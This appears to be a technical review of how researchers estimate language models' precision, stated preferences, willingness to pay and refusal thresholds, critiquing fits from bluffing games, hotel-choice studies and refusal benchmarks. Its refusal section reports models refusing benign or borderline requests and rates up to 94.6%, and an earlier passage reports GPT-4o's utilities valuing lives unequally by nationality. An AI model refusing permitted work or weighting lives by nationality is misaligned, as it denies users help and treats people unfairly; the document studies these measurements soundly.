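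A challenge breaks even when one claim in three is a bluff, because a one-third chance of winning 4 balances a two-thirds chance of losing 2. In the Nash equilibrium, players with a 1 or a 2 always bluff and all others are honest, so players with a number from 1 to 3 bluff two-thirds of the time. The first release gave this rate as 34% because its derivation used different payoffs from those in the software. It also reported that the models had come within 4% of that figure.

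To estimate λ, Pechon-Elkins and Chun treated each round as a separate decision and chose the value that made the recorded claims most likely:

$$\hat\lambda = \arg\max_{\lambda} \sum_t \log \sigma(a_t \mid \lambda)$$

Here $a_t$ is the claim in round $t$, and $\sigma(a_t \mid \lambda)$ is its probability under the logit formula. The payoffs in the formula come from a fixed index of how useful each claim is. The model does not require the two players' probabilities to be correct replies to each other, so it is a model of a single chooser.

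The estimates ran from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini, with 95% intervals of 0.47–0.58 and 0.93–1.31. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun simulated choices from the formula with a known λ, their method recovered λ with almost no bias from as few as 18 games, which suggests that the number of games was not the problem. It is still unclear whether the formula and the index describe real models.

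The repeated prisoner's dilemma gives a reason for doubt. The estimated λ was zero for all six models with usable data, which in the theory means choosing purely at random. But the models that gave genuine answers cooperated between 85% and 99.5% of the time. With single-round payoffs, the formula's predicted cooperation rate cannot exceed 50%, which it reaches at a λ of zero, so zero is the best fit for a model that almost always cooperates. Cooperation may have been sensible over 15 rounds, since defecting could provoke the other player, but single-round payoffs leave this out.

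Pechon-Elkins and Chun's first release called λ a measure of rationality and compared it with estimates of 1.0 to 2.5 for people. They dropped the comparison because λ depends on the payoff units and may also reflect the sampling temperature. They now describe λ as a summary of how closely choices follow their index. A model can also have a high λ and still play badly. GPT-4o-mini had the highest λ in the bluffing game but bluffed only 11% of the time when it held a low number, compared with 67% in equilibrium.

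### A fixed rate predicts better

The corrected version also tests whether the theory predicts choices it was not fitted to. The test covers only whether a player with a number from 1 to 3 bluffed. Pechon-Elkins and Chun fitted several rival theories to 70% of the games, scored them on the other 30%, and repeated this with five different splits. The simplest rival is a fixed bluffing rate, which ignores the payoffs and the player's number. A theory's score is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the model's actual choices. Higher is better, and a coin flip scores −0.693.

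| Model | Bluffing rate | λ from all claims | Score of a fixed rate | Score of quantal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 1.11 | −0.363 | −0.693 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29% | 0.85 | −0.605 | −0.693 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 0.77 | −0.608 | −0.680 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63% | 0.62 | −0.650 | −0.691 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 0.53 | −0.620 | −0.693 |

The fixed rate did better for every model. For GPT-4o-mini, a score of −0.363 corresponds to a typical probability of 70% for each choice, while quantal response did no better than a coin flip. Both theories have one adjustable number, so the fixed rate did not win by being more flexible. The λ fitted to this yes-or-no decision fell to about zero for nearly every model, although the λ fitted to all six possible claims was well above zero. (The Gemini 2.5 figures are less secure, because Pechon-Elkins and Chun had to recover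 many of its moves from answers that had been cut short.)

The Nash equilibrium's overall bluffing rate of two-thirds predicted the play of Claude Haiku and DeepSeek V3 about as well as the fitted rate did. But the equilibrium mispredicted which numbers lead to a bluff. In equilibrium a player with a 3 never bluffs, whereas Claude Haiku bluffed 50% of the time with a 1, 82% with a 2 and 88% with a 3.

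The test is stronger evidence against the index than against the logit formula, because quantal response might have predicted well with a better measure of what each claim is worth. A fixed rate also cannot predict what would happen if the penalty for a failed bluff doubled, whereas quantal response is meant to predict such effects. Pechon-Elkins and Chun did not vary the payoffs, so their data cannot show whether its predictions would have been correct.

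### Temperature and wording

If λ measured only the randomness of sampling, it would fall as the temperature rose. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had Claude Haiku play ten games against itself at each of four temperatures:

| Temperature | Bluffing rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 57.0% | 5.0 points |
| 0.5 | 64.5% | 4.6 points |
| 0.7 | 49.5% | 4.9 points |
| 1.0 | 55.4% | 4.9 points |

The first release took the lack of a trend as support for the view that λ mainly measures rationality, but according to the corrected version, the test was too small to tell. If a single score gap decided between bluffing and honesty, a rate of 55.4% at a temperature of 1 would become 67% at 0.3. But the true rate at 1 could easily be 50.5% or 60.3%, which would become 52% or 80% at 0.3. The observed 57% falls within that range, and it is also consistent with temperature having no effect.

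Claude Haiku was a poor choice for this test because its bluffing rate was close to 50%, where the temperature has little effect. GPT-4o-mini would have been more informative. Under the same assumption, its bluffing rate of 11% would fall to 1.5% at a temperature of 0.5 and to about 0.1% at 0.3, a drop that could show up in as few as ten games.

Wording had a much clearer effect. Pechon-Elkins and Chun replaced the story in the prompt with a formal or a minimal description of the same game. Claude Haiku's bluffing rate stayed near 59%, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 8% to about 65%. With only ten games per version, the size of the effect is uncertain, but a change this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

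A change in precision (λ) cannot explain the shift in bluffing, because changing λ cannot move the bluffing rate for any given number across 50% while the payoffs stay the same. The new wording must have changed something else, such as how the model valued the outcomes or which answer it favoured regardless of them. GPT-4o-mini would have appeared reluctant to bluff in an estimate from the original prompt, but keen to bluff in one from the reworded prompts.

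Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on a game much like the one from Ochs. The row player's top-left prize was two, four or eight times the smallest prize. In every case, Nash equilibrium predicts that the row player will choose top half the time. With the largest prize, all six models chose top in 95% to 99.7% of their answers when they reasoned first. People in an earlier experiment with the same payoff ratios chose it 96% of the time.

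Quantal response equilibrium predicts the direction of this effect but not its size. If both players share one precision, the logit version predicts that top is played at most about 85% of the time in this game. Giving the two players separate precisions, as McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber proposed for people, would allow a higher rate.

Foster also shuffled the order and the letters of the options. In one version of the game, where the top-left prize was four times the smallest, Gemma 4 answered without reasoning and chose top exactly half the time, as the Nash equilibrium predicts. However, it chose top every time top was listed first and never when it was listed second, so it was not mixing. A researcher who saw only the total would have mistaken this order effect for random choice, and a λ fitted to the total would have been wrong for the same reason.

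Foster also had thousands of answers at each temperature, enough to detect an effect that the test with ten games could not. Among models that answered without reasoning, a higher temperature made the choices for each prompt less predictable and moved their frequencies towards 50%.

### Answers that never came

The most striking result in the first release of the bluffing study was false. In that release, Kimi K2 was the only model with a clearly positive λ in the repeated prisoner's dilemma (1.10). It seemed to defect at the right times, and Pechon-Elkins and Chun suggested that its long reasoning might be the cause.

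Kimi K2 had mostly failed to answer. The software allowed 1,024 tokens for each answer, and the model often used all of them on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. The software then recorded a default move without warning. In the prisoner's dilemma the default was to defect, and it accounted for 78% of Kimi K2's moves. Because the other models kept cooperating, these automatic defections scored many points.

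In the bluffing game, the default was to claim a 1, which counted as honest. This default supplied 99.5% of Kimi K2's moves and 86% of GPT-5-mini's, so both models appeared to bluff very rarely. In a comparison auction, the default was the equilibrium bid, so a model that gave no answer was scored as playing perfectly. Pechon-Elkins and Chun have withdrawn the λ values that came from these defaults.

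A similar error affected the test of wording. The first release reported that Claude Haiku stopped bluffing entirely under the new descriptions. The records of those games lacked a field that the analysis program needed, so the program found no moves and reported a bluffing rate of zero.

Studies of refusals face the same problem, because an empty answer looks like a refusal. In the earlier series of chemical requests, the true threshold was at severity 4, with a slope of 1.2 and a temperature of 1. If 20% of answers come back empty at every severity, counting them as refusals makes the model seem to refuse a fifth of even the most harmless requests and moves the apparent threshold to 3.6. Counting them as help moves it to 4.4. Collecting more answers would not correct either estimate.

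Leaving out the empty answers gives the right threshold only if the model is equally likely to return one whether it would have helped or refused. If helping takes more planning than refusing, the model will run out of tokens mainly when it was about to help, and the remaining answers will contain too many refusals.

Missing answers can cluster in particular games. In Foster's records, Qwen3.8 failed to finish 285 of 3,024 answers under a limit of 16,384 tokens, and nearly all of the unfinished ones were in the games with the two larger prizes. The problem was visible because Foster counted unfinished answers, refusals and answers in the wrong format separately. Foster then doubled the limit, after which only 7 of 8,648 answers were cut short.

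## Estimating preferences from what a model says it would choose

The payoffs in a study of stated preferences are unknown, unlike those in a game experiment. Researchers therefore collect many answers about which of two options a model would choose, and look for a set of values that would explain those answers.

### From pairs to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this for 23 language models and 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth. Each question offered two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked for only a letter in reply. The team sent each prompt ten times at temperature 1 and pooled the answers from both orders of the options. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, a program chose which pairs to ask about, favouring outcomes with similar estimated values and outcomes that had appeared in few questions.

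They then fitted Thurstone's model, with a separate mean utility $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$ for each outcome $x$. If the utilities fluctuate independently and follow normal distributions, the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{s}\right), \qquad s = \sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities, and $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. The fitted means and variances are those that best reproduce the observed answers.

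Suppose a kayak has a mean of 1 and a horse has a mean of 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The difference between them has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the model chooses the kayak 84% of the time. Suppose a cloud storage account also has a mean of 1, but a variance of 3.5. The difference between the account and the horse still has a mean of 1, but its standard deviation is 2, so the model chooses the account only 69% of the time.

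A logit fit to these answers would give each outcome a single value and assume the same amount of noise in every comparison. Choice rates of 84% and 69% against the horse correspond to log-odds of 1.67 and 0.81, so the kayak would be worth 0.86 more than the account, and the model should choose it over the account 70% of the time. In the Thurstonian fit, the two are worth the same and the rate is 50%. The two formulas are nearly interchangeable when all the variances are equal, but here the variances differ.

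For Thurstone, the variance described how much an observer's impression fluctuates. When a language model answers with one token, the only randomness, apart from rounding errors, is in the draw of that token, which adds the same amount of noise to every comparison. If some outcomes have a larger fitted variance than others, the difference must come from elsewhere. It can come from response bias, since a pair for which the model answers "A" in both orders looks like a coin flip after pooling. An outcome may also do well against some alternatives and badly against others in a way that no single scale can represent, which the fit can only treat as noise. With only ten answers per prompt, chance also contributes. The fitted variance combines all of these, so it does not measure sampling noise alone.

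The fit was good for large models, and it predicted new choices more accurately as models grew. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Mazeika and colleagues also refitted the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini at several temperatures, and the fitted means had correlations above 0.99 across temperatures. The softmax formula predicts this for one-token answers, because changing the temperature divides every score gap by the same number, which leaves correlations unchanged.

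Pooling the two orders handles response bias less well. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between \$3,000 and a car. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was \$10,000, and the car when it was \$1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model answers "A" to express indifference, which pooling correctly turns into 50%. They support this by showing that utilities fitted to pooled answers predict held-out choices much better than utilities fitted to a single order.

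A constant bias towards "A" would produce the same pattern. Suppose the bias adds 3 to the log-odds of "A" and the model prefers the car by 1. The model then answers "A" 98% of the time when the car comes first (log-odds of 4) and 88% of the time when the money comes first (log-odds of 2). Pooled across both orders, it chooses the car 55% of the time, although without the bias it would do so 73% of the time. The better predictions therefore show that some correction for order is necessary, but not that the model is indifferent.

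Mazeika and colleagues also translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, changed the option labels and put long software logs before them. The utilities of both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained highly correlated across these changes. This is good evidence that the broad ranking is stable, but weaker evidence about close comparisons. The outcomes range from an asteroid strike to half a million dollars, so the correlation would be high even if many neighbouring outcomes changed places.

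### What a model would pay

Close comparisons matter for exchange rates. To estimate these, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities of the same good, such as lives saved in a particular country, and fitted the curve

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

where $N$ is the quantity of good $X$. Two quantities are worth the same when their utilities are equal. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The unknown precision cancels, as it does in any exchange rate, but the logarithm makes the result sensitive to small errors. If $a$ is 0.5 for both countries and the values of $b$ differ by 1.15, the exchange rate is ten to one. If they differ by 0.8, it is five to one.

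Two studies of hotel bookings measured preferences in money. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave language models 240 choices between two rooms in a Hong Kong hotel, which differed in price, view, floor, cancellation terms and other features. They fitted a logit model to the choices and divided each feature's coefficient by the price coefficient to get the language model's willingness to pay for that feature in Hong Kong dollars. They excluded Llama 3.2 3B and several other small models because these mostly chose the first room or appeared to prefer higher prices.

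Reusens and colleagues explain that the logit model's noise stands for differences between the 240 choices that the listed features do not capture. It could not be sampling noise, because these answers came from greedy decoding. The size of the coefficients therefore shows how well a weighted sum of the features predicts the choices. Reusens and colleagues also ran each choice ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and the resulting values were close to those from greedy decoding. The spread between runs was smallest for Gemini 3.1 Pro and largest for Llama 3.3 70B.

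Swapping the two rooms changed some of the values more:

| Willingness to pay (HK\$) | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view, original order | 511 | 116 | 264 |
| Harbour view, rooms swapped | 193 | 365 | 241 |
| Club access, original order | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 |
| Club access, rooms swapped | 1,529 | 1,473 | 725 |

Some of this is ordinary estimation error. For example, in the original order, GPT-4o's response to the view was too weak to distinguish from zero. People asked about the same features in an earlier study were willing to pay HK\$771 for the view and HK\$437 for club access. So all three models gave less weight to the view than people did, and more to club access.

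The description of the club may explain part of the difference. The prompt mentioned the club's breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant, but gave no details about the harbour view. When Reusens and colleagues removed the details about the club, its value fell by about half in all three models. When they added famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets to the harbour view, its value nearly doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two. The added details may have changed the option as well as the wording, since sunsets make a view better. This is less of a concern for the shorter club description, since a hotel club normally offers such services. Paraphrases that kept the same content had little effect on Gemini's values but changed GPT-4o's more, and some of Llama's became negative.

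Extreme values can also come from the denominator, which is the price coefficient. When Gemini was told that the user was on a business trip with all expenses paid, its estimated willingness to pay for club access was HK\$92,562 a night, although the most expensive room in the study cost HK\$3,200. Its values for all six features rose by factors of between 26 and 131, as happens when the price coefficient shrinks towards zero. When Gemini was told that the user was a student on a tight budget, it always chose the cheaper room, so the logit model had no finite solution and no exchange rate could be calculated.

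Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, measured response bias separately. The study gave 28 models choices among 179 real hotels in New York, in both orders, and fitted

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = c + \beta_p(\ln p_A - \ln p_B) + \beta_r(r_A - r_B) + \dots$$

where $p$ is the price, $r$ is the guest review score out of ten, and the dots stand for similar terms for stars, breakfast and other features. The intercept $c$ absorbs any constant tendency to choose the first hotel. At \$250 a night, one extra review point is worth $250\,\beta_r/|\beta_p|$ dollars. In one of Kireyev's fits, GPT-5.4 Mini had a review coefficient of 3.69 and a price coefficient of −4.34, so it would pay \$212 for a point.

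Kireyev calls the overall size of the coefficients decisiveness and their ratio the model's lean. More capable models tended to be more decisive, but decisiveness was unrelated to lean. Comparing only raw coefficients would mostly show differences in decisiveness. Willingness to pay for a review point ranged from \$68 for Gemma 2 9B to \$1,071 for Phi-4 Mini. Even within one family, it ranged from \$107 for GPT-5.4 to \$500 for GPT-5.4 Nano.

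With greedy decoding, five of the 28 models chose the first hotel at least 88% of the time. Greedy decoding can hide a preference behind a bias, because a score gap that always favours the first option gives the same answer however much the gap varies. Kireyev therefore tested these five models again at a temperature of 0.7, along with two models that had weighed the options:

| Model | Chose first hotel at 0.7 | Price coefficient, greedy | Price coefficient at 0.7 |
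|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Llama 3 8B | 91% | −0.59 | −0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | −0.55 | −0.73 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | −0.01 | −0.17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59% | −1.33 | −2.51 |
| Qwen3 4B | 18% | −1.59 | −1.42 |

Four of the five models kept choosing the first hotel. Qwen3 0.6B stopped, but price and quality explained very little of its new choices. The two comparison models kept the signs of their coefficients, although two models are a small sample. Added sampling noise should shrink a coefficient, as it did slightly for Qwen3 4B. But Gemma 3 4B's price coefficient nearly doubled, which is hard to explain by sampling noise alone.

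The two Llama 8B models usually chose by position, but in the rare cases where they didn't, both responded weakly to price. This suggests that a model can follow position and still have some preferences. Kireyev excludes both models from the preference estimates, which is cautious given how little of their behaviour price explains. Their token probabilities, which Sun and Zhang call model belief, would show whether price also moved the score gap when the answer stayed the same.

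Prompt format affected the lean more than temperature did. Kireyev tried four other formats on six models. When told to book for a value-conscious client, all six became willing to pay more for quality, and Gemma 2 9B's value for a review point rose from \$70 to \$215. Letting the models reason before answering lowered the value in all five models Kireyev tested this way, and Phi-4 Mini's fell from \$1,020 to \$147. A change in decisiveness would have multiplied the price and review coefficients by the same factor without changing these values. The ranking of the models changed less than the dollar amounts, and every review coefficient stayed positive. The data therefore support the claim that GPT-5.4 Nano leans further towards quality than GPT-5.4 Mini, but they do not establish one fixed price for a review point.

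### Points against pain

The older paper *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) tested a trade-off between points and pain instead of money and quality. The researchers told nine models to choose 1, 2 or 3 and to maximise their points, which equalled the number they chose. They also told the models that choosing 3 would bring a momentary feeling of pain, rated from 1 to 10. Without the pain penalty, every model chose 3 in all fifty runs.

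Keeling and colleagues ran each pain level fifty times at a temperature of 1 and fitted a logistic curve to the rate at which the model gave up the third point. If the curve has intercept $\beta_0$ and slope $\beta_1$, the model gives up the point half the time at a pain level of $-\beta_0/\beta_1$. This switch point is another exchange rate, the amount of stated pain that offsets one point. The formula gives a switch point for any nonzero slope, even if it falls outside the pain scale, so the curve alone does not show that a model switched.

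Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ switched, choosing 3 in most runs at low pain levels and avoiding it in most runs at high ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the steepest curve, with each extra level of pain multiplying the odds of choosing 3 by 0.06. Llama 3.1 405B responded to the pain level but did not clearly switch. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain however mild it was.

The results were less orderly when pain was described in words instead of numbers. Command R+ increasingly avoided pain up to "extremely intense" but returned to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus always chose 2 when it answered, but it refused to play 78% of the time for "extremely intense" pain and only 8% of the time for "excruciating" pain. Keeling and colleagues counted refusals as giving up the point, so their curves don't show whether a model was avoiding pain or declining the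 whole question. A logistic curve is also suitable only if more pain always pushes the choice in the same direction, which it did not for Command R+.

In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) studied the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, during the same task. They also measured the gap between the model's scores for "2" and "3", which sampling noise does not affect. A linear formula could classify prompts by whether they mentioned pain or pleasure, using the model's internal activity, without error from the first layers onwards. Much of this may reflect the words themselves, since counts of words and word pairs alone also separated the prompts fairly well. Activity in later layers also tracked the stated intensity.

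To test whether this information affects the choice, Bianco and Shiller added a "pleasure minus pain" signal to the activity in one layer. Without the signal, the average gap was 1.25 in favour of "2", equivalent to choosing "2" over "3" 78% of the time at a temperature of 1. The strongest signal they tried raised the gap to 2.19 (90%), and the strongest signal in the opposite direction lowered it to −0.31 (42%). Small signals had almost no effect, and in a neighbouring layer the effect was reversed. A signal of the same strength aimed directly at the two tokens moved the gap by 50 or more, so the method can produce much larger effects.

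The internal evidence therefore supports a modest causal link between the pain signal and the choice. It does not support the graded trade-off that Keeling and colleagues described in other models. Gemma avoided the painful option almost regardless of how intense the pain was, even though the intensity was readable inside the model. Likewise, Mazeika and colleagues could predict utilities from models' internal activity, but this does not by itself show that models use those utilities to decide.

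### Dividing a pot of money

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) assumed a specific form for the utility function. They had models play a dictator game, in which the model offers a share $p$ of a pot of money to another player and keeps the rest. The other player cannot punish a low offer, so a purely selfish model would offer nothing. Most of the ten models offered close to half under at least some descriptions of the game.

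Cook and colleagues explain the offers with a theory of inequality aversion by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. The value of an offer is

$$v(p) = (1-p) - \alpha\max(1-2p,\,0) - \beta\max(2p-1,\,0)$$

The first term is the share the model keeps, $\alpha$ is its dislike of having more than the other player, and $\beta$ is its dislike of having less. Adding double exponential noise to these values gives a logit formula. Cook and colleagues use $\lambda$ for the size of the noise, the inverse of precision, and report all their estimates as logarithms. Converted back, the estimates for Mistral 7B v0.3 are $\alpha = 1.81$, $\beta = 1.66$ and a precision of about 3. The human values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are about 0.42 and 0.49, and Cook and colleagues conclude that nearly all the models dislike inequality more than people do.

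The scale problem affects these estimates. The value of an offer changes at a rate of $2\alpha - 1$ as the offer rises towards half, and falls at a rate of $1 + 2\beta$ beyond half. The choice probabilities depend only on these two rates multiplied by the precision, so the data can determine two quantities, but the model has three unknowns. For example, doubling Mistral's precision while lowering $\alpha$ to 1.16 and $\beta$ to 0.58 leaves the probability of every offer unchanged. The reported values are therefore one of many sets that fit equally well, and $\beta$ could be any positive number.

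If, among offers below half, a model is more likely to make those closer to half, then $2\alpha - 1$ must be positive whatever the precision. This means $\alpha$ must be above 0.5, which is higher than the human average of 0.42. The data can therefore still show that such a model dislikes having more than the other player more strongly than people typically do, but not how much more strongly.

The offers also depended on the model's role. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended giving away about 1% of the pot when it advised the player who divides it, but offered about 44% when it played that role itself in an otherwise similar description. As with the reworded bluffing game, a change in precision cannot explain this. If a researcher fits answers from both roles together, the noise term will include a difference that sampling did not cause. Gemma 3 offered 0% under every description, so Cook and colleagues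 could not estimate its parameters.

### Whether the utilities are preferences

The answer format can matter as much as the role. In an informal experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between pairs of tasks drawn from a set of twelve, including writing a poem, planning the sabotage of nuclear power plants and doing nothing. In one format, the models replied freely and another model worked out which task they had chosen. In the other, they had to name one of the two tasks. The experimenter fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a logit model for paired choices, and set the rating of doing nothing to zero.

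Each task's rating had the same sign in both formats and for both models, but the sizes often differed. Some of the difference arose because the models frequently refused to choose between two harmful tasks when they could reply freely, which left little data on those tasks. But for other tasks, the confidence intervals for the two formats did not overlap. A change in precision could explain matching signs with different sizes, but only if all the ratings differed by the same factor.

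A further test offered sequences of two tasks, whose ratings roughly followed the sum of the individual tasks' ratings, as expected if the ratings measured value. But for Claude Haiku 4.5, doing nothing ranked below many single tasks and above sequences of those same tasks. A change in precision cannot explain this, because it cannot reverse a ranking. The model may prefer doing one task to doing nothing but would rather do nothing than do two, as a person might, or the longer question may have changed how it answered.

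The best argument for a latent preference starts with the consistency of the models' choices, which rank hundreds of outcomes with hardly any cycles and give similar rankings in seven languages. A habit of answering "A" or choosing familiar words would not produce this. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models' utility for a gamble was close to the average utility of its possible results. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time even on open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, where there is no option A to favour.

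But we can't tell from consistent answers whose preferences they express. Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as particular American politicians and used the same method to estimate utilities for each one. The utilities for Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 with those for Donald Trump. The model could consistently apply a standard it had adopted for a single question. Its ordinary answers could also come from a learned idea of what a helpful assistant ought to prefer.

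Zhou and Ackerman (*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, 2026) tested whether a model's utilities affect its work. They fitted Thurstonian utilities to seven models' choices about policy proposals and numbers of lives saved across countries, religions and animal species. The utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the text won. In each pair of prompts, one outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the texts without seeing the outcomes.

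Zhou and Ackerman compared the effect with that of other changes to the prompt:

| Comparison | Win rate of the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility against low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urged to make an effort against not urged | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

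High-utility outcomes made no reliable difference for any combination of model and task. Even the top of the interval, 53.6%, corresponds to log-odds of only 0.14. Urging the model to make an effort produced log-odds of 1.20, so the models were capable of better work and the judges could recognise it. The result for harmful causes shows that the models did not ignore the sponsor.

High-utility outcomes failed to improve the texts even when the alternative was no outcome at all, which similarity between outcomes does not explain. Similarity might explain the lack of improvement when the alternative was another outcome, since saving lives in one country is about as good as saving them in another. A model could rank such outcomes consistently while caring little about the difference, because a choice rate measures a difference in value only relative to the noise.

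A better reply is that a preference does not have to act as an incentive. A translator who prefers one charity to another may work equally hard for both, and training may have taught models to do their best whatever the reward. The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that a model pursues high-utility outcomes in everything it does, but it is compatible with a narrower kind of preference that affects behaviour only when the model has to choose between options. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues that is consistent with this. In that study, models' preferences matched the donations they recommended and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

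## Measuring the point at which a model refuses

A refusal has an effect that an answer to a survey question lacks, because the user goes without help. To find where refusals begin, a researcher sends a model requests of different severity, counts the refusals at each step and fits the refusal curve

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \sigma\big(a(s-\tau)\big)$$

where $s$ is the severity, $\tau$ is the refusal threshold and $a$ is the slope. When the answer is a single token, the slope is $\beta/T$ and the threshold does not depend on the temperature. With whole texts as answers, the slope also picks up everything else that makes refusals irregular.

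### Floors and ceilings

Some refusals have nothing to do with severity. A company's software may block every message that contains a certain word, a model may explain that it cannot open a link, or a researcher may count an empty answer as a refusal. A model may also misread a dangerous request and answer it. Two more terms allow for this:

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \gamma + (1-\gamma-\delta)\,\sigma\big(a(s-\tau)\big)$$

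Here $\gamma$ is the floor, the refusal rate for the mildest requests, and $1-\delta$ is the ceiling, the rate for the most severe.

Leaving out the floor and ceiling terms makes the fitted slope too shallow. Suppose $a$ is 1.2, $\tau$ is 4, and both $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are 0.1. At severity 8, the model refuses 89% of the time (log-odds of 2.1). Without the floor and ceiling, it would refuse 99% of the time (log-odds of 4.8). A researcher who fits the simpler curve will therefore conclude that the model's choices are noisier than they are. If the ceiling is below one half, the model has no refusal threshold, because its refusal rate never reaches one half. In that case, $\tau$ is only the severity at which the refusal rate is halfway between the floor and the ceiling.

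Changing the temperature can show whether a floor in the refusal rate is real or comes from sampling noise. With a slope of 1.2 at a temperature of 1, sampling alone makes the model refuse 2.7% of requests at severity 1. At a temperature of 0.5, that rate falls below 0.1%. Refusals caused by a word filter would continue at the same rate.

### Who grades the requests

To measure the point at which a model refuses, researchers have to decide which requests are more severe. In *RefusalBench*, Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic wrote 47 sets of three biological research requests. Within each set, only the risk changes, from benign to borderline to dual-use (useful for both research and harm), so a difference in refusals cannot come from the topic. In May 2026 they sent the requests to 19 models, whose rates of outright refusal ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Three models failed to refuse even a separate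 group of 15 requests that every model should refuse.

The three tiers have an order but no defined distances between them. Suppose a model's log-odds of refusal are −2, 0 and 4 for the three tiers. The points do not lie on a line if the researcher numbers the tiers 1, 2 and 3, but they lie exactly on a line with a slope of 2 if the numbers are 1, 2 and 4. The researcher cannot tell from the refusals which numbering is right, so cannot test whether the curve is logistic, and the slope depends on an arbitrary choice. The order is still enough to place this model's threshold at the borderline tier.

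Some of the refusals may not come from the models. In the same study, 99.8% of the outright refusals from Anthropic's models received the same reason code. Brkic and colleagues infer from this that there are a few fixed refusal templates, and they attribute the high refusal rate more to how users access the models than to the models' weights. If a separate filter produces a refusal, the model's token scores and temperature do not affect it.

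A single scale of severity may also leave out what makes a request borderline. In Larsen's data for Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label, compared with 22% of requests about hacking and none about self-harm. Yet reproducing a song is less dangerous than breaking into a computer. On a scale of danger, the copyright requests would rank near the bottom and still draw many refusals, which would look like a floor on the refusal rate.

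Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, sorted 300 requests on ten topics into five levels of harm and tested four models on them. The models refused 0.3% of the requests at level 3, labelled borderline, and 57% of those at level 4, labelled likely harmful, so the labels did not match the models' behaviour. A logistic curve through these two rates reaches 50% refusal at level 3.95 and has a slope of 6.1 log-odds per level.

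The 57% does not mean that a typical request at level 4 gets refused 57% of the time. A model could always refuse 57% of these requests and always answer the others. Suppose that the grader's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\omega$, and that the model refuses every request whose true severity is above $\tau$. The refusal rate among requests with grade $s$ is then

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \Phi\left(\frac{s-\tau}{\omega}\right)$$

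The curve is smooth even though the model's choices contain no noise. Its slope shows how well the grader's scale matches the model's, so a researcher who reads it as the precision parameter of quantal response equilibrium would mistake a mismatch between the two scales for noise in the model's choices.

Repeating the same request separates sampling noise from grading errors, because only sampling noise makes the repeated answers differ. Gondil sent each request in three phrasings. The two Claude models made the same decision on all three for 87–89% of requests, and GPT-5.2 did so for 75%. Gondil also reports that virtually no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and concludes that models are rarely ambivalent, but the design nearly rules out that range because three answers can only give rates of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Larsen collected twenty answers per request and found that,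 for 7.9% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the most common label covered only 40–60% of the answers.

### A scale that never reaches the threshold

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested OLMo-3 7B, an open model, on requests at five levels of severity. The wording changed as little as possible while the intention became worse. An illustrative example runs from help with a monthly budget to help with laundering money. The refusal rates for the harmful versions were 0%, 17%, 0%, 17% and 17%, and the model never refused the benign ones.

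A logistic curve fitted to these five rates crosses 50% at a severity of about 9, but the scale ends at 5 and the refusal rate barely changes across it, so that figure is an extrapolation from very little evidence. The data could at most support a threshold somewhere above 5, and even this is uncertain. If the top level had only six requests, its 17% rate would be a single refusal, and the true rate could be as high as 64%, which would put the threshold below 5.

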